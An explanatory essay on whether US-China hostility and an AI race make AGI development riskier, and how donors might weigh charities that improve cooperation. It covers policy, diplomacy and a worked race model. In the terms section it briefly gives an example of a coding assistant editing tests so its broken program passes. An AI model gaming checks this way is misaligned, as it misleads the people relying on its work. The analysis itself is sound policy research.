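# How international hostility and an AI arms race affect risk-taking in building artificial general intelligence, and how donors should weigh it

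## The argument and the judgements it requires

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. Since about 2009, a few researchers have argued that hostility between states could make the arrival of AGI more dangerous, because governments that fear one another may test their systems less, build them for worse purposes and misjudge the risks. Brian Tomasik (2013) applied this argument to donors' choices in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*. If hostility raises the danger, a charity that improves relations between states does good that the usual accounts of its work leave out. By the same reasoning, those accounts also leave out the harm done when a charity worsens relations.

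Tomasik wrote the essay in December 2013 and last revised it in February 2016. His argument has several steps, and a donor who wants to use it has to make a judgement at each one. It also uses half a dozen terms that people often use loosely.

### The terms

An AGI would be a single system that could draft a contract, debug a program and plan a laboratory experiment, each about as well as a competent person hired for the job. Researchers disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score AI systems from 0% to 100% on the kind of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that definition, arguing that human cognition isn't general in any meaningful way.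 This disagreement matters less for Tomasik's argument than it might seem, because a government will race for a system that it expects to bring decisive power, whether or not the system would pass any test of generality.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human, for instance a system that does AI research better than the whole staff of a leading laboratory. If such a system designed its own successor, and the successor did the same, progress could become extremely fast. Writers on the subject call this an intelligence explosion. The word "superintelligence" has recently gained a second, much looser meaning. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* uses "super intelligence" as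 another name for AI. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a dialogue with China "on SI", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He described a dialogue in which the two countries warn each other of serious incidents and compare ways to test models before release. None of that requires machines that outclass every human, so donors shouldn't infer from government talks on "superintelligence" that governments are preparing for AI of that kind.

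Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. A coding assistant is misaligned in a small way if it is asked for a working program and instead edits the tests so that its broken program passes. The fear is that a system people can no longer switch off could fail in the same way. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

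That is also a fair example of arms-race thinking, in which each side speeds up its AI development because it fears that the other will get there first. Arbel and Tokson give another example from Vice President Vance, who objected to an American pause for safety because of who would be ahead at the end of it. He worried that Americans could end up living under AI that China controls.

Such fears can create what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own defence look like threats to another, which responds in kind. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, takes the idea from Robert Jervis's 1978 work and gives an example from the First World War. Germany became interested in chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and both sides suffered more without either gaining a significant military advantage.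 The dilemma depends on fear. A state may also race simply because it wants to dominate its neighbours, but in that case reassurance won't slow it down.

The last term, flow-through effect, comes from charity evaluation and means an indirect, often long-run effect of a charity's work beyond the benefit it aims at. GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, gives the example of bednets against malaria in its blog post *Flow-through effects* (May 2013). People who sleep under the nets can contribute more to society, which helps others in turn, and these indirect benefits could conceivably be much larger than the direct one. GiveWell thought such effects were good on the whole, but Tomasik was less sure. His *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013), written a few weeks before the essay on arms races, follows the consequences of safer seat belts. They save lives, but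 the survivors eat meat, and more people drive, which means more greenhouse gases and perhaps more political instability. His verdict on whether the seat belts do good overall changes with nearly every step. Cooperation was one of the few things he expected to do good in most possible futures.

### Where the idea came from

The argument began with a comparison to nuclear weapons. Several writers had called for regulation to slow work on human-level AI. Enthusiasts replied that competition between countries would defeat any such rule, and said it had already defeated efforts against nuclear proliferation. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, asked how the two cases differ. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) then set out three differences in an extended abstract for the essay volume *Singularity Hypotheses*.

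One difference between AI and nuclear weapons is the value of a small lead. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the later ones still gained a deterrent. In an intelligence explosion, a rival a few months behind could be many generations of technology behind, perhaps far enough for the leader to disarm it safely. The second difference is the danger of development itself, since an advanced AI might cause a catastrophe before anybody chose to use it as a weapon. The third is that a ban on AI would be harder to check, because bombs need rare materials and large, conspicuous plants, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but that controlling AI would be harder.

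They also described the incentive that later work has built on. An AI disaster would threaten all of humanity, but the benefits of being first would go mainly to the winner, so each competitor has a reason to trade safety for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, October 2013) modelled this trade-off mathematically, and Tomasik cited it two months later.

When Tomasik revised his essay, he added material from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which appeared after the first version. Chapter 14 describes a "race dynamic" in which all the projects sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 28*, Bostrom hoped collaboration would bring more safety, slower progress, less damage from conflict, more sharing of safety ideas, and a fairer division of the gains. Tomasik was less sure about the sharing,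 because rival teams keep both their safety and their capability insights to themselves. Rivalry might therefore slow AGI down while also making it less safe, and he left the net effect open.

The idea has since spread, including to established security institutes. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the beliefs that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence, above all the belief that it would bring a decisive military advantage, also make such a race extremely dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the greatest risk lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself.

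### The chain and the questions that decide it

Tomasik doesn't number his premises. Written out, they go roughly like this:

1. Governments will probably build AGI, or control those who do.
2. Hostility between governments increases risk-taking, hostile motives and errors of judgement in building it.
3. Cooperation between governments reduces all three.
4. Some charities affect how much governments cooperate.
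5. So people who evaluate charities should count that effect.

He bases the first premise on national security, finding it unlikely that the militaries of powerful countries would let private AI research continue indefinitely. He cites the Manhattan Project, the Space Race and ARPANET (the forerunner of the internet) as evidence that the US government can make technical breakthroughs when it tries hard, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for the view that a government that got serious could probably outspend any company. He allows three exceptions. AI might improve so suddenly that nobody sees it coming, the developers might stay hidden, or they might move to a country where no government can seize the project. He gives the premise only "a decent chance", and would accept a weaker version in which governments merely work closely with a company. A donor therefore needs to ask who will decide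 how much testing is enough when AGI is close. If officials make that decision, or can put pressure on those who do, relations between states can affect it even though a company owns the machines.

The second premise combines three claims, which Tomasik supports unevenly. He argues that rivalry increases risk-taking because a competitor skimps on safety measures to improve its odds of winning. It's unclear how much it would skimp, since it gains nothing if it destroys the world. He also argues that hostility affects motives, making countries more inclined to use AI as a weapon. As an example, he suspects that builders in a cold war would balk at including the enemy in coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. A donor has to judge whether hostility would change what a government asks AGI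 to do or only what it says about the other side. Tomasik gives little support for the third claim, about errors of judgement. He thinks that governments might fail to realise the risks and that conflict would make this worse, but he doesn't explain why. Shulman and Armstrong partly explain it by arguing that the powers most optimistic about the risks are the most likely to take the lead. That could happen even if rivalry didn't change any leader's judgement, so a donor should ask whether rivalry distorts leaders' beliefs or just favours the most optimistic leaders.

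Premise 3 is not quite the reverse of premise 2, because hostile governments can sign a treaty and less hostile ones can still fail to agree on anything. Tomasik's remedies address both cooperation and hostility. They include better treaties, stronger international institutions and better verification (the means by which parties check that the others keep an agreement), as well as trade, democracy and weaker nationalism. He notes that the race would be pointless if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won. The premise depends on whether states can agree to restraints that change what they build, and can tell when somebody cheats. His doubt about sharing also applies here, because cooperation that pools knowledge of how to build AGI might bring it sooner.

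The fourth premise requires judging what a given donation would change that would not have changed anyway. Tomasik acknowledged that world peace is hardly a neglected goal, so donors shouldn't expect easy gains, though he thought nuclear nonproliferation was underfunded even compared with anti-poverty work. He also worried that publicity about arms races might start one, which would make some well-meant work harmful. The fifth step is to compare this work with other charities. The effect may be real but too small or too uncertain to change any ranking of charities, and Tomasik guessed that direct research on AI safety was worth more.

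The first four premises all have to hold, so the argument can't be more likely to succeed than the least likely of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a donor gives the first three premises 80% each and the fourth 5%, with each figure assuming that the earlier premises are true. The chance that all four hold is then about 2.6%. If further research made the first three certain, that chance would still rise only to 5%, so this donor should focus on researching the fourth.

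Each premise concerns the size of an effect, so judging how likely the premises are to be true isn't enough. Roughly, the benefit of a donation is the reduction in hostility it produces, times the fall in the chance of catastrophe for each unit of hostility removed, times the loss in a catastrophe. Catastrophe here means a disaster on the scale of losing human control over advanced AI, or a war that the race sets off. The loss would be enormous, which is much of the argument's appeal. But if either of the other factors is zero, the donation has no benefit, and if one is negative, the donation does harm, which the size of the loss magnifies.

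The argument doesn't need every part of its premises to be true, though. Premise 2 needs only one of its three effects to be real, provided that the others don't push the opposite way. If each effect independently had a 50% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real would be 87.5%. The argument also works with a weaker version of premise 1, because a government can shape how a company builds AGI without owning the company.

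### Arms races, technology races and company rivalry

People use "AI race" for at least three different contests, and they often use evidence about one to prove something about another.

Scharre uses Michael Wallace's strict 1979 definition of an arms race, under which the military spending of two or more countries must grow abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. Military spending normally grows by 4 or 5% a year in real terms, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10% and sometimes by as much as 20 or 25%. By that definition, Scharre found no AI arms race in 2021. US defence spending on AI research and development was estimated at $5 billion for fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the Defense Department's budget, and in a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez he put the share at roughly 1%.

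These figures barely affect Tomasik's argument, although his title refers to an arms race. He fears a technology race, in which states compete to build AGI first and the winner gains a military advantage as a result. Shulman and Armstrong made this distinction explicit in 2011, when they wrote that drones don't greatly disrupt the balance between leading militaries, since a state that lags slightly can still deter its rivals with older weapons, including nuclear ones. A country could pursue AGI as fast as possible without any abnormal growth in its defence budget, particularly if private investors pay for the computers.

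Scharre thinks that countries may be in a less dangerous kind of technology race, to adopt AI across their industries much as they once industrialised. The stakes can still be large. By 1900 Europe had 62% of the world's manufacturing output and China had 6%. But such a race lasts for decades, so there is far less reason to skip a safety test to gain a month. Arbel and Tokson think that competition in AI is broadly of this kind, with no finish line, because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had mastered the approach four months later. Arbel and Tokson grant that self-improving AI is the strongest reason to expect a lasting lead, but they doubt that the gains would compound fast enough. Tomasik assumed the opposite, that whoever builds the first AGI can take over the world. How dangerous a technology race is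 depends heavily on which view is right, and evidence about how governments feel towards each other can't settle that.

Companies, meanwhile, compete for customers. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that the leading companies work for profit and are not building weapons. If one of them cut its testing from months to weeks because a competitor across town was about to launch, that would be good evidence about company rivalry but would do little to support Tomasik's argument, since the competitor would still be there if relations between Washington and Beijing improved. Commercial rivalry also doesn't have to lower safety. Miles Brundage, replying to Bostrom in the *Superintelligence 28* notes, suggested that customers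 might reward safer products and that better AI firms might invest in safety out of self-interest.

The two rivalries feed each other. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with many industry insiders among its members. In 2021 the commission warned that China's progress should concern all Americans and asked for a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI. Arbel and Tokson find lobbyists invoking China to argue against state-level regulation, and they suspect that the race gives laboratories a convenient excuse for neglecting safety. If they are right, hostility between countries reduces safety inside companies by discouraging governments from regulating them. Better relations would then remove the excuse but not the commercial pressure.

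## Establishing whether governments are racing

American officials constantly describe AI as a race with China. That alone doesn't show that either government is racing, because the word also helps to sell policies that officials want for other reasons. A donor can learn more by asking four questions about each country:

1. Who directs and pays for the work? In the Manhattan Project the US government did both.
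2. Is AGI the stated goal? Governments also promote AI for factories, hospitals and drones, and none of that needs AGI.
3. Does policy change when the rival makes progress? A country that would follow the same plan without a rival isn't racing, however fast it moves.
4. Do officials give up precautions and name the rival as the reason?

The question about precautions is the most directly relevant to Tomasik's argument, because he cares about rivalry only to the extent that it makes AGI more dangerous. A government could leave the work to companies, never mention AGI, and still reduce safety by refusing to regulate those companies for fear of falling behind China.

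### The United States

Companies direct and fund the American work. According to the think tank Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. That is more than a hundred times the Pentagon's estimated 2020 budget for AI research and development, and close to the whole US defence budget that year, about $700 billion.

Tomasik thought that governments would probably take over AGI development and could outspend the companies. Thirteen years later, private companies still run the leading American projects, and outspending them would cost the US government about as much as it spends on its armed forces. The government could still seize a project without outspending the companies, but it may have little reason to do so until AGI looks close. Tomasik's prediction could therefore still come true, but his weaker version, in which governments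 work closely with companies without replacing them, is a safer assumption for donors.

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for and acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman judged in January 2025 that the idea had not yet much influenced military or industrial policy. Well over a year later, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies is voluntary, so the companies still decide how much testing is enough.

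The Trump administration's stated goal is to lead in AI as a whole. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in the title, the administration calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). In November 2026 Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", but his administration uses "SI" loosely, so the remark doesn't commit anyone to building AGI. Company leaders are more specific. Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do.

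The Biden administration also aimed to stay ahead of China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes two Axios journalists who recalled that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff came back to China. By their account, officials who talked publicly about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs privately weighed every risk by whether it would keep China from beating the United States on AI.

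Export controls on chips are the US policy aimed most directly at China, so their history is a fair test of whether US policy follows Chinese progress. The Commerce Department issued the first of these rules in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Their stated aim was to slow China's military modernisation, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. A year later, the department extended them to more chips and more chip-making equipment. In January 2025, the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). That May, Trump's officials announced that they would not enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

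For some time after that, US policy didn't look much like racing. In November 2025, following trade talks with China, the Commerce Department suspended for a year a rule that extended its blacklists to any company at least half owned by firms already on them (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The US also let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US government hasn't consistently adopted a racing posture. They seem right, since a government convinced that the first AGI would bring lasting power would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to build one.

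In November 2026 the US government returned to tightening its controls on AI chips. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but apparently they could rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened. On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to restrict such rentals. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies with headquarters or parent companies in China more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts that amount at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The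 limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so companies can't avoid it by splitting the work between sites. Operators who already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

BIS described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this wording as evidence that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Over four years, then, US chip policy has responded to military worries, trade bargaining and scandal as well as to Chinese progress in AI.

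Export controls are also odd evidence of a race, since they slow the rival without speeding up work in the country that imposes them. They could help safety if a longer lead gave American companies time to be careful, but they could equally persuade Beijing that it is in a race.

There is better evidence that fear of China leads the United States to forgo some precautions. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration cites the danger of losing ground to competitors when it argues against regulation. After the September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to a Reuters report carried in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Hegseth's remark about imperfect alignment and Vance's objection to a pause fit the same pattern.

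But rivalry is only one of the reasons. In November Trump told Fox News that he was open to reasonable regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. That argument is about money, and it would still apply if the US and China were on good terms. Rendall and colleagues also say that in early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency targeted every federal employee still on probation, which by their account meant dismissing most of the government's AI staff, including people who worked on safety. Those dismissals were part of general staff cuts, not a response to China.

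### China

Companies also do the leading work in China, though the state supports it with plans, funds and bank lending. The largest single figure is the 1 trillion yuan of investment that the state-owned Bank of China announced, according to *The three main doctrines*. This money is not specifically for AGI, and at 2025 exchange rates it is roughly $140 billion, about a fifth of what the four American companies announced for 2026 alone.

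China's official plans have mostly been about using AI. In August 2025 the government announced its "AI+" initiative, which promotes AI across the economy. At a Davos discussion that Geopolitechs published as *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, the Chinese professor Gong Ke noted that the document doesn't mention AGI or chips. He didn't think this meant the government overlooks their importance. He said it puts more weight on getting AI into production and daily life, and wants to move AI from chat to products and services.

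The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is harder to interpret because it uses a Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, that can mean either "AGI" or merely "general-purpose AI". ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that when Beijing used the phrase in 2017, readers could safely take it in the weaker sense. The 2026 plan uses a separate term for general-purpose large models, so the weaker reading no longer fits well. Many people who follow Chinese AI had assumed, with relief, that Beijing saw the technology only as a source of economic growth. ChinaTalk thinks that assumption is becoming difficult to defend. The argument is serious, but it rests on the wording of a planning document, and such plans mention many technologies.

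Company founders Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba do talk about AGI as a turning point in history, but Brookings treats them as exceptions in an industry that competes on other things. Founders' ambitions are also weak evidence about the Politburo. The word "AGI" has become fashionable too. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that advertises itself as being "all about bubbles". When a reader objected that few employees at Chinese companies know what AGI really means, Qian replied on ChinaTalk by wondering how many employees know it at American AI companies outside a few frontier laboratories. Qian suggests asking what "AGI" means in the case at hand and who "China" is before deciding whether China takes AGI seriously.

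Even if China's leaders wanted to race, chips would be the main limit on what they could do. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, practitioners at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai described Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind the international leaders, and one called them "less than H100". Chinese companies therefore still trained their best models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-generation hardware, which they accessed through partners abroad. The November rule targets this arrangement. How much it will slow Chinese companies should become clearer in 2027.

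China has also been slow to buy the chips it can get. In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said there had been a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would probably encourage its companies to buy every H200 on offer. The low orders suggest that Beijing values self-sufficiency more than speed, as one would expect from a state preparing for a long industrial contest. They could also reflect a fear that Washington will cut off supplies, which would make domestic chips the safer choice. Asia Times (2026) reported before the September summit that Chinese commentators describe the controls as a reason to build a separate industry. Under either explanation, China is responding to American policy, but it is not clear that it is responding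 to American progress towards AGI.

China is much closer to the United States in models. The Lowy Institute describes the Chinese laboratories as "doggedly in pursuit" of the American leaders, with a gap that varies slightly over time. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. That gives its leaders a reason to race if they come to think the prize is worth pursuing.

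China's public position on precautions is quite unlike Washington's. In July 2026 Xi called for shared rules and technical standards, and in November he asked the United States to coordinate with China to keep AI under human control. But conference speeches are weak evidence of how a government treats its own laboratories. There are also hints of a more guarded attitude. *The three main doctrines* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States, and the Asia Society mentions public reports that Beijing was considering restricting exports of its best models.

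### The claim that the race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, has made the most sustained case that China isn't racing to AGI. In his book chapter *The most dangerous fiction* (2026), he concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He makes a similar argument in an essay for The Wire China, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, contrasting China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

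The argument is that a race requires at least two competitors who are trying to win, and the strongest advocates of racing for AGI are almost all Western. The existing competition for AGI is mainly between American companies. Those companies gain from the story that governments are racing, because it makes regulation look like surrender. Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors traced how the industry spread this story, and a Transformer article based on their work describes newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The article gives the example of the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest single risk of AI is that China wins global dominance. Rendall and colleagues accept most of this account, though they concede that some of the story's promoters probably believe it.

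The ChinaTalk article is the best reply to the factual part, because it covers a plan that China published in March 2026 and shows that the evidence can change. Rendall and colleagues also point to an NBC report from October 2025, with a headline about China starting to talk about superintelligence. If Beijing had decided to race, it might well have kept quiet, so the absence of public statements is only weak evidence that it isn't racing. The evidence from chips is stronger, because a secret national project would be unlikely to depend on rented computers in Malaysia that Washington could cut off with a licensing rule.

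In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society regards both the competition and the risks as real. But he questions the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins permanently, and that the only rational policy is to move as fast as possible while denying China as many chips as possible.

On Tomasik's argument, a race could do harm even if it began as a fiction. An American official who wrongly believes that China is about to build AGI has the same motive to skip a safety test as one who is right. Rendall and colleagues add that if people come to believe there is a race, China may feel compelled to join it, and the belief could become true. But if the fear rests on a mistake, accurate reporting on Chinese laboratories and budgets might reduce it more than warmer relations would, so a donor should compare the two.

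On the evidence up to December 2026, American companies are racing each other to AGI, and the US government wants to stay ahead of China and resists some regulation for that reason. Chinese companies are close behind, with state support. It is unproven, and on balance doubtful, that the Chinese government wants AGI for itself, and soon, but the Five-Year Plan makes this less doubtful than it was a year earlier.

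### What the two governments have agreed

Governments in an all-out race would discuss safety with each other very little, so their diplomacy is further evidence of whether they are racing. It has produced more meetings than commitments, and several of the commitments are known only from one side's account.

Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The first formal round took place in Geneva in May 2024 and apparently did not cover nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced this and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The agreement covers only that decision, and neither side agreed to any inspection.

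The next agreement came when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that both claimed "stability" but meant different things by it, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine. Officials planned to hold the first AI talks of Trump's presidency in September, shortly before Xi's return visit, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

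At the Washington summit that month, the two governments jointly announced a channel for handling AI incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Some other details in Berkowitz's report come only from the White House, including the claim that China had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

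The announcement didn't specify which incidents would justify a warning or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents to it, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Such a channel could keep an accident from becoming a confrontation, but it wouldn't restrain how anyone builds AGI. McGuire suspected that relations between the two countries would allow little more than the summit's limited results.

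Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. BIS had scheduled its new chip rule to take effect that day, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety. The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but its account describes no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted.

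The next day Bessent gave CNBC a fuller account, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" that day, without giving details. For now the agreement on military decisions should count as an American official's report of a conversation. By contrast, Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reported that on the same trip Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a joint declaration on nuclear weapons, reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

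Even if Xi did agree, Bessent's wording is loose. He also summarised the understanding as one that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Nearly every military operation today would meet that standard, as would one in which a general approves a list of targets that an AI system drew up. Bessent added that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition over AI, in which he said the United States must stay ahead. If his account is right, the understanding limits one use of AI but not the pace of development.

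The two leaders may meet once more in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described a meeting there as expected. By 5 December it was unclear whether Xi would come. Trump said Xi would, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), but Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa la summitul* (2026) reported that Trump had promised only that China would be represented, without saying by whom. If they meet, a Chinese statement repeating Bessent's account of the military understanding and an opening date for the incident channel would each be more useful than another show of friendliness.

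## Calculating how rivalry lowers safety

A donor who hopes to reduce hostility needs to know how much safer that would make AGI. Nobody can measure this directly, because AGI will arrive only once, so researchers have built mathematical models of a race in which each competitor can gain speed by giving up safety. Armstrong and colleagues published one of the simplest in 2013, and several later models extend it or respond to it. Working through this short model shows where its alarming percentages come from.

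### The 2013 model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 1 (every precaution and no chance of catastrophe) to 0 (no precautions and certain catastrophe). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe.

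Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and takes every precaution, and so scores −0.2. A rival with a capability of 0.5 can beat it by choosing any safety level below 0.7. If it does, the world faces a risk of more than 30% that it wouldn't have faced if the stronger team had won.

µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. When µ is 1, that equals the full difference in score between the least and most skilled teams possible. When µ is 10, skill nearly always decides the race, and a team gains little by being reckless.

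A team values its own success at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe.

### How much safety a team gives up

The easiest case to solve is when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This is fairly plausible because, as Armstrong and colleagues pointed out in 2013, organisations knew how much staff and money they had, but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Since all the teams are equally ignorant, they all choose the same safety level, and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning.

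To find that level, consider one team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, while the others stay where they are.

- The gain: the cut changes the result only if the team was going to lose by less than ε, and the chance of that is ε/µ. The team values winning at s and losing at s(1 − e), so the difference between them is se. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ.
- The cost: with a chance of 1/n the team was going to win anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a catastrophe by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

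The team keeps cutting precautions while the gain exceeds the loss, so it stops when se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en). If this is more than 1, the team takes every precaution, since 1 is the maximum. Otherwise the risk of catastrophe is 1 − µ/(en).

Tomasik left open how much a competitor would skimp on safety, but the formula gives an answer. The gain from cutting corners is proportional to s, so it shrinks as everyone becomes more reckless, because winning is worth little if the race will probably end in catastrophe. The teams therefore stop before safety reaches zero. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, they stop at a safety level of 0.5.

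Armstrong and colleagues also solved two cases in which the teams know more. If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weak teams take more risk than strong ones.

If every team knows every team's capability, only the gap between the best two teams, ∆, matters. When the leader chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up can win only by going below s − ∆. Winning is therefore worth at most s − ∆ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. The runner-up prefers to lose as long as s is no higher than ∆/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of catastrophe.

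The overall risk in each case is an average over all the capabilities the teams might have. For µ = 1 it comes to:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving enmity lowers the risk in every column. With two teams, the risk falls by 50 percentage points when the teams have no information, 25 points when they have full information, and only 11 points when each team knows just its own capability.

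### Why the risk falls to zero

The zero in the table is weak evidence for funding diplomacy because it depends on the particular numbers chosen. With two teams and µ = 1, the risk reaches zero exactly when enmity falls to 0.5. At an enmity of 0.6, it is still 17%. Even at 0.5, the risk is 33% with a third team, or 56% with two teams that each know their own capability.

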